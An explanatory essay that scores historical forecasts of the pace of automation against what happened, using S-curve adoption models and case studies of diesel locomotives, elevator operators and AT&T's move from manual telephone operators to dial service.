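# How accurate past claims were that automation would arrive gradually

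## What it means to say that automation arrives gradually

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Economists, engineers and company presidents have argued for more than a century about how quickly it happens. Many have forecast that it would happen slowly, with machines taking decades to spread, or workers retiring and changing jobs faster than machines could displace them. Some of those forecasts include a date and concern a machine whose history is now complete, so anyone can check them.

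Forecasts of the pace of automation have been wrong in both directions. In 1930 Samuel Vauclain, chairman of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, a large Pennsylvania builder of steam engines, said in a speech that advances in steam technology would keep steam dominant on the railroads until at least 1980. According to White (2026), in *The Death Of Steam*, steam locomotives last outnumbered diesels on American railroads in 1951, almost three decades before Vauclain's date. In 1940 Rose Sullivan told a committee of Congress that "in a few years" telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized", with automatic switches in place of the operators who connected calls by hand. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) follows that change at AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones. AT&T replaced its last local operators with dial service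 in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California, more than three decades later than Sullivan predicted.

A gradual claim, such as Vauclain's, is a dated prediction that a given kind of automation will take ten years or more to spread, or will remove jobs slowly enough for workers to leave by ordinary turnover. A fast claim, such as Sullivan's, is a dated prediction that automation will spread, or remove most of the jobs concerned, in less than ten years. The ten-year line is a convention, and some cases fall awkwardly close to it.

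### Three measures

People who disagree about the pace of automation are often talking about different quantities.

The starting delay is the number of years between the invention of a machine and its first regular use in the main market. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, and AT&T put in its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, a delay of thirty years. The length of the delay depends on which market counts as the main one. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes an exchange in La Porte, Indiana, that opened with Strowger's system in November 1892, and measuring to that date would give a delay of three years.

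The spreading time is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final share of use, which may be less than 100%. If one farm in five never buys a machine, the machine's final share is 80%, and its spreading time is the number of years it takes to go from 8% to 72% of all farms.

Local job loss is the fall in employment at one workplace or in one town after a machine is installed there. For telephone operators, it followed the cutover, when an exchange or town switched from human operators to dial service. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* reports a "large, swift, permanent decline" of 50 to 80% in the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators in a city after its cutover. That figure doesn't measure what happened to the women themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, reports that later cohorts of young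 women found clerical and service work instead, while women who were already operators were more likely to have lower-paying jobs or no job ten years later.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose an engineer invents a machine for folding hospital linen in 1950. Because it keeps jamming, hospital laundries don't start using it regularly until 1970. The country has 1,000 of these laundries, each employing 40 people to fold linen. A tenth of the laundries own the machine by 1975 and nine-tenths by 2005. Installation takes a weekend and cuts the number of workers a laundry needs for folding from 40 to 8.

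This change is gradual across the country but sudden inside a single laundry. Nationally, the starting delay is 20 years and the spreading time is 30. Between 1975 and 2005 the country loses 25,600 folding jobs, or about 850 a year, from an initial workforce of about 37,000. If one folder in ten quits every year anyway, the number who quit is several times the number of jobs lost. But in a single laundry, 32 of the 40 people lose their jobs on one Monday, in a year when perhaps four would have left on their own.

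Whether turnover can absorb the job losses therefore depends heavily on how much advance notice there is. With a tenth of the staff leaving each year and no new hires, the laundry would need about fifteen years to shrink from 40 folders to 8. If four in ten left each year, it would need a little over three. Employers can also fill the last months with temporary workers, and telephone exchanges kept a transitional workforce before a cutover. With planning, a sudden installation can therefore happen without sudden dismissals.

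### The S-curve

Adoption commonly starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Plotted against time it makes an S-curve, and the usual formula for it is the logistic function:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(-k(t - m)))

Here s(t) is the share of its final level of use that the technology has reached in year t, from 0 to 1, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The year of half adoption is m, because when t equals m the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and s is one half. The steepness of the rise is k, measured per year, and a larger k means a faster rise.

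The spreading time depends only on k. To see why, divide the share that has adopted by the share that has not:

s / (1 - s) = e^(k(t - m))

Take natural logarithms of both sides and solve for the year:

t = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 - s))

At 90% adoption the ratio s / (1 - s) is 9, and at 10% it is 1/9, whose logarithm is -ln 9. The curve therefore passes 10% at m - (ln 9)/k and 90% at m + (ln 9)/k. The gap between them is

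2 × (ln 9)/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.4/k

A technology with k = 0.44 spreads in ten years, right on the line between fast and gradual. The linen folder has a k of about 0.15. (Some writers measure from 15% to 85%, which gives 3.5/k for the same curve, so spreading times from different studies need converting before anyone compares them.)

Two observations are enough for a rough estimate of k. Feigenbaum and Gross report that 32% of telephones in the Bell System, AT&T's network of operating companies, were dial in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The ratio of dial to manual telephones rose from 0.47 to 1.5, and its natural logarithm rose by 1.16 in ten years, so k is about 0.116 and the spreading time about 38 years. White gives 22,590 steam and 19,014 diesel locomotives in 1951, and 6,266 steam and 26,563 diesel in 1955. The same calculation gives a k of about 0.40 and a spreading time of about eleven years.

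These curves are rough. Extended backwards, the telephone curve puts a tenth of Bell telephones on dial by about 1917, before AT&T had installed any. Actual adoption also stalled during the Depression and again during the Second World War, when government limits on copper effectively stopped new installations. Locomotive counts don't measure work done, because a diesel spent far less of its life in the repair shop than a steam engine.

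Even when adoption follows a logistic curve exactly, its early years are easy to misread. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 2.4/k, where k is the curve's growth rate, which is more than half as long as going from 10% to 90%. In 1941, by White's figures, diesels hauled 0.2% of American rail freight. Ten years later they made up nearly half of all locomotives in service. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the flat part of the curve would have expected steam to last for generations.

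### Scoring a prediction

To score a prediction, we record it in its original words if they survive, along with who made it and when. We note whether it concerns capability (what a machine can do), spread (how many users have it) or jobs. We then record what happened and in what year. The error is the predicted year minus the actual year, so it is positive if the change came sooner than predicted and negative if it came later.

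Vauclain's claim was about the spread of diesels, and its error is at least +28 years, measured from 1952, the first year in which diesels outnumbered steam engines, to 1980, the earliest date his speech allowed. The quotation is secondhand and traces to Marx (1976), *Technological Change and the Theory of the Firm*, a study of how managers at the big steam builders behaved as diesels displaced their product. The American Business History Center's *The Unsung 20th Century Technology That Disrupted an Industry* also describes the builders' leaders giving speeches in the 1930s about the steam locomotives of 1980. The gist of the claim therefore seems reliable, though its exact wording is less certain.

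Sullivan's prediction is harder to score because "a few years" contains no number. If it means five, the predicted year is 1945, and the error is -33 years, since the last cutover was in 1978. If "completely" can mean 90% of telephones, the rough curve above reaches that point in the mid-1950s, or somewhat later given the wartime halt, and the error shrinks to ten years or a little more. The prediction was too early on either reading. When the wording is ambiguous like this, it is fair to use the reading kinder to the forecaster and report the other beside it.

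Claims about a technology's spread need to be judged separately from claims about jobs, because a technology can spread for a long time while the number of jobs it was expected to cut grows. Around 1917 AT&T's engineers expected dial equipment to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. Dial then spread as described, but by Price's figures the number of operators in the country rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 in the middle of the century, because demand for telephone service was growing. Someone who predicted in 1920 that operators would dwindle as dial spread would have been wrong about operators for thirty years.

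Accounts of what happened need as much checking as the predictions. White had earlier written that steam was dominant as late as 1955, but moved the date to 1951 after a reader's letter, citing Census Bureau statistics. The four-year change makes little difference to the verdict on Vauclain's prediction, but it would decide the verdict on a forecast that looked five years ahead.

Marking each claim only right or wrong would also lose too much information. If diesels took about eleven years to spread, a forecaster who said "ten years or more" as they took off was right. Vauclain also expected gradual change but missed by 28 years.

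### Claims with no date

Many forecasters give no date. They write that a change won't happen "for years to come" or "in the foreseeable future", which is hard to prove wrong. If the change happens after two years, "for years to come" was still literally true, and if it happens after fifteen, it can be described as beyond the foreseeable future.

One workable rule is to read an undated gradual claim as predicting that the change will take at least ten years. If the change comes sooner, the claim was wrong. If it doesn't, the claim counts as "not refuted", which is weaker than "right". An undated fast claim ("soon", "any day now") is wrong if the change hasn't come within ten years. Neither kind of claim yields an error in years, and both are left out of any success rate. Even the failures are left out, because counting them without the claims marked "not refuted" would make gradual forecasters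 look worse than they were.

The rule still requires judgment. Duncan Fraser, president of the American Locomotive Company, Baldwin's main rival, predicted in 1944 that no single type of locomotive would dominate, "at least in the foreseeable future". *Corporate Culture And Marketing In The American Railway Locomotive Industry* (Churella, 1995) contrasts this prediction with the fact that the company built its last steam locomotive in 1948. Diesels passed half of the national fleet eight years after Fraser spoke and four-fifths about eleven years after. Whether he failed the ten-year test depends on how large a majority counts as dominance. Claims about direction are easier to judge. Joseph Ennis, a senior vice-president at the same firm, said in late 1945 that steam had "an expanding role" ahead of it, which was wrong on any reading.

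The trap also arises with a careful writer, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, who wrote in 1964 that "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" to handle the mixture of calls that operators still dealt with, such as credit-card and conference calls. Price treats this as a forecast that was soon proved wrong. The Bell System installed its first permanent fully electronic exchange in 1965, and the number of operators fell from just under 250,000 in 1960 to 40,000 by 1984. But Baker's claim was about what machines would be able to do, and neither fact tests it directly. A new exchange can't necessarily take a credit-card call, and the number of operators can fall for other reasons. Baker also wrote that "it is possible" that the relative decline of operators "may be nearing an end". Because that claim is hedged twice, later job losses could not contradict it.

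### Cases people remember

The other problem is that wrong predictions are easier to remember than accurate ones. Vauclain's speech makes a good story because Baldwin stopped building locomotives in 1956. If a railroad official had guessed in 1940 that diesels would need roughly fifteen years to replace steam, the guess would have been about right, but people would have had no reason to retell it.

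Selective retelling can make past forecasts look much less accurate than they were. Suppose that 80 of 100 old forecasts were roughly right and 20 were badly wrong, and that writers retell one in twenty of the good ones and half of the bad ones. Four good forecasts and ten bad ones stay in circulation. A reader who knows only those fourteen would conclude that forecasters of automation are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

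The same selection affects which technologies get studied. Historians study the telephone switch partly because its adoption took ninety years. Feigenbaum and Gross mention several quick changes that get less attention in arguments about automation, none of which replaced a famous occupation. Farmers took up hybrid seed corn fast wherever it suited local conditions, because it required no dramatic change in how they farmed. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much reorganization of medical practice.

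The overall direction of the bias is unclear, because stories about steam builders make claims of gradual automation look foolish, while stories about telephone exchanges make them look wise. Forecasters use the term reference class for the set of past cases they treat as similar to a new one, and base rate for the frequency of an outcome within that set. If the reference class consists of famous cases, the base rate partly reflects what makes a case famous. Adoption statistics that cover many technologies, remembered or not, partly correct for this, but they seldom include predictions.

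## Elevator operators

Elevator operators are a well-known case because automation eliminated almost the whole occupation. About 95,000 Americans did the job in 1950. Steve Henn's National Public Radio report, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, found that New York City had not many more than 20 operators left.

An operator had two main duties, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Door Operators*: driving the car and working the doors. To drive, the operator moved a lever called the car switch and released it at the right instant to stop the car level with the landing, which took practice. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *When You Need a Lift* described Connie Hall, who ran a 1922 car at the San Bernardino County courthouse, slightly overshooting the second floor before landing flush with it. Operators also watched signals showing where people were waiting, passed those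 floors when the car was full, and tried to keep latecomers from jumping into a departing car. Hall also did work that push buttons don't do, such as signing for packages and giving directions.

### One duty at a time

Inventors first tried to automate the driving. The architectural historian Lee Gray traces their work from a patent application of 1886 in his Elevator World series, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. John Clark, a Boston engineer, proposed a car with one button for up and one for down, which the rider had to hold until the car reached the right floor. Andrew Coyle's design of 1891 had call buttons on the landings and a button in the car for every floor, which the rider pushed once. Coyle also put a switch in the floor of the car that disabled the landing buttons while anyone was aboard. This kept strangers from calling the car away mid-journey, but it meant the car could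 carry only one person or party at a time.

From 1898 Otis, the leading American elevator maker, sold a fully automatic electric model for private houses. Its brochure showed a small girl on tiptoe reaching for a button. In 1902 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested one and recommended a medal. In its report, which Gray quotes, the committee explained that the problem was hard because a machine for untrained riders had to handle every combination of actions they might take, whereas a building busy enough to pay an attendant could leave much to the attendant's judgment.

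These cars were far too slow for offices. Gray lists eight steps in each ride: the passenger called the car, opened the doors, got in, closed the doors, pressed a button, opened the doors, got out and closed them again. Nobody else could use the car until the last step was done.

To illustrate how much this mattered with invented numbers, suppose 500 people arrive at a ten-story office building in the same half hour. Each rides alone for an average of 60 feet, in a car that travels 200 feet a minute and needs 12 seconds for its doors at each stop. The ride up and the empty trip back take 18 seconds each and the doors take 24, for a total of one minute. One car carries 30 people in the half hour, so the building needs 17 cars. If each car instead carries ten people, stops at seven upper floors and climbs 100 feet, the round trip takes 156 seconds, but a car moves about 115 people in the half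 hour and five cars are enough. Power doors that need only 5 seconds a stop would reduce the number to three.

Engineers made these improvements over about 35 years. Otis developed a self-leveling device in 1915, and the company's centenary history, *Otis Elevator Company*, records that the US Navy used it on mine-layers. Signal control followed in 1924. The operator pressed a button for each floor that passengers named, and the car stopped automatically at those floors and wherever someone was waiting. Until then, a car's speed was limited by how fast its operator could read the passing floor numbers. Cars with signal control could stop accurately from twice the speed, which made taller buildings worth putting up. The Empire State Building opened with 58 of these cars, all of which needed operators to press the buttons and close the doors.

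In May 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for a patent on "collective control", a system that needed no operator. According to Gray, the car stored every call and picked up everyone going its way, and other cars joined in when demand rose. Passengers still worked the doors by hand, and Otis marketed the system mainly for apartment houses, where two cars running day and night needed four operators at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. Power doors were already available for cars with operators, but Gray suggests that manufacturers may have thought them unsafe without one.

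Unattended doors took another two decades. A timeline by the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950. Offices also needed group control, a way to direct a whole bank of cars during rush hour. Time's *Goods & Services* described an Otis system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, that sent the cars mostly up in the morning and mostly down at quitting time. Otis said this made push-button cars practical in busy offices for the first time, and the system cost only 2½% more to install than cars with operators. According to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011), the first new office building with such elevators was the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas. The California Company Building in New Orleans followed a few months later, in October 1950.

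### The job grew for fifty years

The counts below are in thousands and come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and the detailed tables that follow it. The bureau gives two figures for 1950 because it later changed how it classified occupations.

| Year | Elevator operators (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13 |
| 1910 | 25 |
| 1920 | 41 |
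| 1930 | 68 |
| 1940 | 87 |
| 1950 | 94 or 97 |
| 1960 | 77 |
| 1970 | 37 |

The number of operators rose about sevenfold in the half century after Otis began selling an elevator that a child could run. The largest increase came in the 1920s, when signal control automated most of the skilled part of the work. Builders were putting up more and taller buildings, and every car still needed an operator.

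The number of operators fell slowly at first, by about 2% a year between 1950 and 1960, and then by about 7% a year between 1960 and 1970. If one in ten operators left the job each year anyway, turnover could have absorbed the national loss in both decades.

### Fear, the strike and the traffic

In the best-known version of this history, which Henn's report follows, the driverless elevator arrived in 1900 but the public was not ready for it. Riders walked in, looked around and walked out. Then New York's operators went on strike in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and the industry won riders over with advertisements and soothing recorded voices.

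The strike was certainly large. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, counts fifteen thousand strikers in the city's commercial buildings and more than a million and a half workers who stayed home or milled about in the streets. The strikers included doormen, porters and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides into arbitration, and the arbitrator's terms favored the strikers. Freeman puts the loss to the economy at an estimated hundred million dollars. (Henn gives the same figure as lost taxes, but federal tax collections fell by eight million dollars a day, which over a week doesn't come near it.)

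The story does not explain the delay well, given when and where people already rode alone. In *Vertical Traffic*, a 1936 New York Times article reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper, Victor Bernstein counted 800 automatic cars among the 950 passenger elevators in Queens. In the Bronx, nearly 60% were automatic. So at least tens of thousands of New Yorkers were operating elevators themselves a decade before the strike, in boroughs full of apartment houses.

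Riders might still have been more nervous in a forty-story tower than at home, but the engineering history is also evidence against fear as the reason buildings kept operators. In the 1920s some busy buildings had "dual control" cars, which operators ran during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran themselves the rest of the day. Frightened riders would surely have wanted an operator at night as much as in the morning, but the buildings needed operators only when traffic was heavy.

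The 1945 strike doesn't explain the timing any better. New York's building workers had already struck in March 1936, when, according to Time, tenants climbed the stairs for 15 days, about three times as long as in 1945. The number of operators in the country still kept rising. After the 1945 strike, owners kept paying for elevators that needed operators. In 1947 the Woolworth Building kept its 35-year-old machines and fitted them with signal control. Time reported that operators ran all eight cars in the 22-story Universal Pictures Building, built on Park Avenue in the late 1940s. The first operatorless office elevators appeared in Dallas and New Orleans rather than New York.

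The strike may have sped up automation a little. It showed owners how much they depended on their operators, and the settlement presumably made operators more expensive. But the strike did not provide doors that were safe without an operator, and Otis had already been working on operatorless systems for decades. Historians of the strike tend to focus on its other effects. Parziale's (2021) thesis connects it and a later dockworkers' strike to the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions. Miller (2026), who used to repeat the popular story, concludes in the newsletter article *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* that 25 years separated the first elevator that could run itself from the first office tower that used one, and that the strike did not close the gap.

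Public fear did matter after 1950, when automatic elevators could do the operators' work. Westinghouse introduced a "Phantom Voice" in a New York office building in 1954 to tell passengers to press their buttons and let go of the doors. Otis followed with "Elevoice" a year later. Manufacturers would be unlikely to have built these systems if every rider had been at ease. Fear probably kept some operators in automatic cars for a few years, a small part of a delay that lasted 52 years if counted from Otis's house elevator of 1898.

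### The predictions

Bernstein's 1936 article contains the earliest of the forecasts. He wrote that Manhattan depended mainly on operators and would probably continue to do so "for years to come", because manufacturers designed the modern automatic elevator for private houses and small apartment buildings, and it did not suit skyscrapers. The claim has no date, so under the rule for undated gradual claims it needed to hold until 1946. It did, as the strike of the previous autumn had shown. The verdict is "not refuted", but his reasoning deserves more credit than that, because he named the real obstacle, which lasted another fourteen years. The reprint gives Manhattan 11,000 automatic elevators, which is doubtful because that would be more than half of the borough's 20,680 passenger cars, and Bernstein wrote that it depended mainly on operators. The figure may be a misprint for 1,100.

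Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, made a similar claim in a May 1950 patent application for a system in which operators at a ground-floor console would watch passengers by television and send the cars to their floors. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* quotes the application, in which Shirley wrote that operatorless cars were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. Otis was disproving this within months. In December 1952 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that operators expected to keep their jobs for "many, many years". The national number of operators in 1960 was still four-fifths of the 1950 number, so their forecast passes the ten-year test on the national count, though operators in New York fared much worse.

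In the mid-1950s, after a ride in the Westinghouse talking elevator, The New Yorker reported that most elevators going into big new buildings were designed to be automatic. It predicted that operators would run them until owners believed that tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing", after which the operators would go and the elevators would fall silent. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* reprints the passage. The forecast depends on a condition and gives no year, so we can't calculate its error, but its direction was right. The wait was also fairly short, since by 1963 New Yorkers commonly rode alone. Anyone who took the forecast to mean ten more years of operators in the new cars would have been wrong.

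The New Yorker's remark about new buildings is also the best available indication of how quickly builders switched. In 1950 operatorless office elevators were a novelty in a couple of Southern cities, and four years later most new elevators in big New York buildings could run without an operator. The share of all elevators in use changes much more slowly than the share of new installations, because old machines last for decades.

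Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, predicted a fast decline. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (Real Time 1960s, 1963) reports that in November 1963 he said the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade. The number of operators in the city had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, a drop of about 9% a year. Ten more years at that rate would have left about 3,800 in 1973, or 11% of the 1950 number. The forecast was therefore about right if the decline kept its pace and "a thing of the past" can mean nine-tenths gone. The census series doesn't count New York separately, so it can't be used to check the pace. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because a few operators were still working in the city when Henn made his report.

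Shortman's starting figures also look rough. Interpolating between the censuses gives about 62,000 operators nationwide in 1963, some 32,000 fewer than in 1950. If New York alone lost 25,000, the rest of the country lost only about 7,000 in those thirteen years. This is possible, since New York had many new office towers, but Shortman's figures and the census may not count the same people.

### The Empire State Building

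According to the same 1963 report, the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. Its managers planned to start installing automatic elevators in December 1963 and to have 58 running by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million. They expected to dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years.

The cost comes to about $34,500 a car. To recover $2 million in five years, the building had to save $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 for each operator dismissed. With interest at 5%, the same savings would take almost six years to recover the cost. In 1927 an Otis representative assumed $1,000 a year for an apartment-house operator. At that rate the $2 million would have taken 31 years to recover, though the equipment would also have cost less in 1927.

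The 58 cars match the number with signal control in Otis's history, so these were presumably the original elevators. This explains why the most famous office building in the country did not convert until thirteen years after Dallas. A developer building a new tower in 1950 could buy automatic cars for 2½% more than ordinary ones. The owner of a tower with working elevators had to weigh the full price of conversion against the wages it would save, and could reasonably wait until the machines were due for an overhaul.

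The change was sudden for the operators. The plan removed 65 of 100 jobs in about two years. With a tenth of the staff leaving each year, turnover would have removed only 19 in that time. Removing all 65 through turnover would have required about 41% of the staff to leave each year. Meanwhile, the national number of operators was falling by about 7% a year.

### One occupation in 271

Elevator operators are well known today in large part because of a sentence by the economist James Bessen. His paper *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census (press accounts usually say 270) to 2010. Many had disappeared, but Bessen could attribute only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. In the breakdown that Fox News reported, another 32 occupations, such as boardinghouse keepers, disappeared because of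 falling demand, and five more, such as telegraph operators, because of technological obsolescence.

Bessen's finding is much narrower than the claim it is often quoted to support, that machines rarely take jobs. He counted only occupations that vanished from the census list, and an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its workers and stay on the list. The count of one also depends on how he separated automation from obsolescence. He classed telegraph operators as obsolete because they lost their work to a newer technology, but the distinction might not have mattered much to them. Counting all five obsolete occupations as automated would raise the total from one to six, which is still only about 2% of the list. The starting year matters as well, because an occupation that machines had eliminated before 1950 could not appear in the count.

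Bessen himself distinguished partial from complete automation. When machines do part of a job, the product gets cheaper, people may buy more of it, and employment can rise. In his example, nineteenth-century weaving, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the number of weavers grew. Elevator operators fit both cases. Self-leveling and signal control still left work for a person in every car, and the number of operators rose for decades. Once machines could also handle the doors and rush-hour traffic, cheaper elevator rides could no longer create work for operators.

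Bessen's count of occupations eliminated by automation does not measure how quickly automation happened. Elevator operators, the only occupation in that count, still numbered 37,000 twenty years after the first operatorless office elevators. Bessen says the number of telephone operators also fell, but the count excludes them because the occupation survived.

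## Telephone switchboard operators

Unlike elevator operators, telephone operators stayed on the census list of occupations, but machines took over their main task, connecting local calls. AT&T completed the change in June 1978, which was 89 years after Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch. The delay is surprising because the company had few of the usual reasons to be slow. It was the country's largest employer for most of the century, had no trouble raising money, and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. Its engineers were testing automatic switches by the early 1900s.

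### From Strowger's switch to Santa Catalina

Strowger was an undertaker in Kansas City. Feigenbaum and Gross repeat, as an allegation, the story that the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. In the later form of the system, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they reached the right telephone. The company that sold the switches supplied "independents", the thousands of telephone firms that formed outside the Bell System after Bell's original patents expired in 1894. Only a handful of independents bought the switches, especially for small rural exchanges that had trouble keeping an operator on duty around the clock.

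AT&T began its own experiments in 1902 and studied Strowger exchanges in five cities in 1904. According to an internal company history written in 1937, AT&T's early automatic equipment "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". Human operators were quick and accurate in exchanges of almost every size, and machines did not match their speed and accuracy until about 1917. So for most of the thirty years before AT&T began to automate, the equipment it declined to buy was no better than its manual system.

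In 1917 AT&T's engineering department began advising the regional companies to install dial service in large cities with several exchanges and to keep operators in towns with only one. The regional companies were free to decide for themselves. The Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone Company was the first to install dial service, in Norfolk in November 1919. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939.

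Dial's share of Bell telephones grew to 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940. Big cities switched to dial first, according to the dates Feigenbaum and Gross collected for about 3,000 cities. The table omits New York because they could not always tell which borough a newspaper report meant.

| First cutover | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 29 | 38,900 |
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,800 |
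| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,100 |
| After April 1940, or never found | 2,660 | 4,100 |

Independent telephone companies made most of the cutovers before 1920, which explains why the first group of cities is smaller than the second. Santa Catalina Island, the last place to change over, had about 2,000 residents.

### What the switchboard was connected to

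Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow start mainly to interdependence, the degree to which automating one task forces changes in the tasks around it. Connecting calls was one task, but almost all of a telephone company's other work had developed around the women who connected them.

In a large city a call usually passed through two operators. The "A" operator saw a light on the switchboard, asked the caller for the number and passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the telephone at the other end. At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. A machine that only connected calls didn't do the A operator's other work, which was timing calls, writing billing tickets and helping callers who had a bad number or didn't know how to reach someone.

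Numbering was a less obvious problem. In a city with several exchanges, a telephone number was the name of the exchange followed by four digits. Callers could say the name to an operator but could not dial it, because dials had only ten positions. AT&T put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange name. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service may not have been possible without this seemingly trivial change. Customers also needed new telephones with dials, new numbers and new directories.

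Technicians also had to rewire the exchange, and sometimes the company had to put up a new building for the machines. While a city was partly converted, passing calls between automatic and manual exchanges required special switchboards. Accountants had to deal with the fixed cost of machinery instead of a wage bill that rose and fell with traffic. Telephone companies needed regulators' permission to change their prices, and they often asked for higher rates when dial service arrived. They also had to teach the public to dial, through newspaper and radio announcements, short films before the movies and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resented having to do the operator's work.

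Preparing a single exchange for automation typically took two or three years. Technicians then cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

Two other explanations are weaker. The first is that AT&T had little reason to hurry because it was a regulated monopoly. But regulators limited its profit to a rate of return on the capital it invested, which if anything encouraged it to buy machinery. Britain and Australia, where state postal organizations ran the telephones, were no quicker. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. The second explanation is that operators' duties were too intertwined to separate, but AT&T did separate them and gave the leftover duties to other workers. After a cutover, telephone companies employed more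 clerks, mechanics, managers and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians.

### When half a change is worse than none

Feigenbaum and Gross turn this argument into a small economic model. A firm has n activities, such as billing, long-distance service and keeping the directory. Each activity requires its own task plus one task that all of them share, which for a telephone company is connecting calls. The firm can do any task by hand or buy a machine for it at a fixed cost, θ. The machine lowers the cost of its task by α/2. An activity is also cheaper by β when its own task and the shared task use the same technology, because methods of the same kind fit together.

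The table lists the cost of one activity under each arrangement, excluding the price of the machines. The example uses invented values of α = 0.20 and β = 0.15.

| Arrangement | Cost of one activity | Example | Machines to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 1 − β | 0.85 | 0 |
| Machine connects calls, the rest by hand | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Machines do everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 | n + 1 |

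The model's key condition is that automating only the shared task lowers costs if the saving on the task, α/2, is greater than the value of matching technologies, β, and raises them if it is smaller. This condition doesn't depend on the price of the machine. In the example, the firm would be worse off even with a free switch, because each activity would cost 0.05 more than before.

Full automation saves α (0.20 in the example) on every activity, but the firm has to buy a machine for every task. If α is small compared with θ, that isn't profitable either, and the firm stays entirely manual. It changes only when its market grows or the machines improve, and then changes many things at once, roughly as AT&T did.

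In the model, interdependence can delay a firm's automation for a long time. But Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate α or β, so the model can't be used to determine how much of AT&T's thirty-year delay was due to interdependence. The trials of the early 1900s may also have failed simply because the switch was not yet good enough to save much. In the model, this corresponds to a small α, which discourages automation even when β is zero.

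### Why small exchanges came last

By the 1920s AT&T had most of the new numbering and billing methods it needed, but after the Norfolk exchange converted, it took almost sixty years to finish the rest. Most of that time had to do with the size of towns.

An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. As a network grew, operators had to reach more switchboard positions and pass calls through more hands, so the cost of manual service rose faster than the number of customers. If manual service costs c per possible connection and automatic service costs c′, switching to dial saves about (c − c′) × Q²/2. A town with 10,000 subscribers therefore saves about a hundred times as much as a town with 1,000, with only ten times as many customers to pay for the equipment.

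AT&T's managers worried about this growth. In May 1930 W. M. Orbach warned in an internal memo that if it continued, the company would "in a few years" need most of the young women in American cities as operators. The growth stopped almost immediately, as the number of telephones in the country fell from 18.5 million in 1927 to 17.4 million in 1932.

The pattern of cutovers fits the formula. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. City size predicted the date of a cutover far better than any feature of the local labor market, and cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert sooner. Since 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940, many small exchanges were probably bound to convert late.

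The formula understates what small exchanges stood to save by automating. The first independents to buy Strowger's switch were often small rural companies, which wanted it because a tiny exchange needs someone awake all night even if nobody calls. For several decades, AT&T evidently did not find this a strong enough reason to automate.

### Checking the fitted curve

The logistic curve fitted earlier to the 1930 and 1940 dial shares (k = 0.116) reaches 99% adoption in 1976, two years before the Catalina cutover. It reaches half adoption in mid-1936, ln(0.68/0.32)/0.116 = 6.5 years after 1930, and 99% another ln(99)/0.116 = 39.6 years later.

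This looks like a remarkable forecast from two numbers, but the path in between fits less well. Feigenbaum and Gross plot AT&T's own series from 1913 to 1972. It has the general shape of an S, broken by the pauses of the Depression and the Second World War. The fitted curve has no pauses and, besides starting too early, it differs from the history in two places:

- A curve this shallow needs 33 years to climb from 1% to 32%. The Bell System did it in little more than a decade, so the 1920s were about three times as fast as the curve.
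- The curve rises from 65% at the start of 1942 to 74% in mid-1945, years in which the Bell System added almost no dial service.

The value of k comes from the 1930s, when the Depression was slowing adoption. Some of the agreement in 1976 is therefore luck, because the low rate from that decade happened to make up for the wartime halt, which the curve leaves out. A logistic curve also never reaches 100%, so it can't give the date of the last cutover. If the Bell System passed 10% during the 1920s and 90% in the mid-1950s or a little later, the actual spreading time was thirty-odd years rather than 38. The shorter time is still several times the ten-year threshold between fast and gradual.

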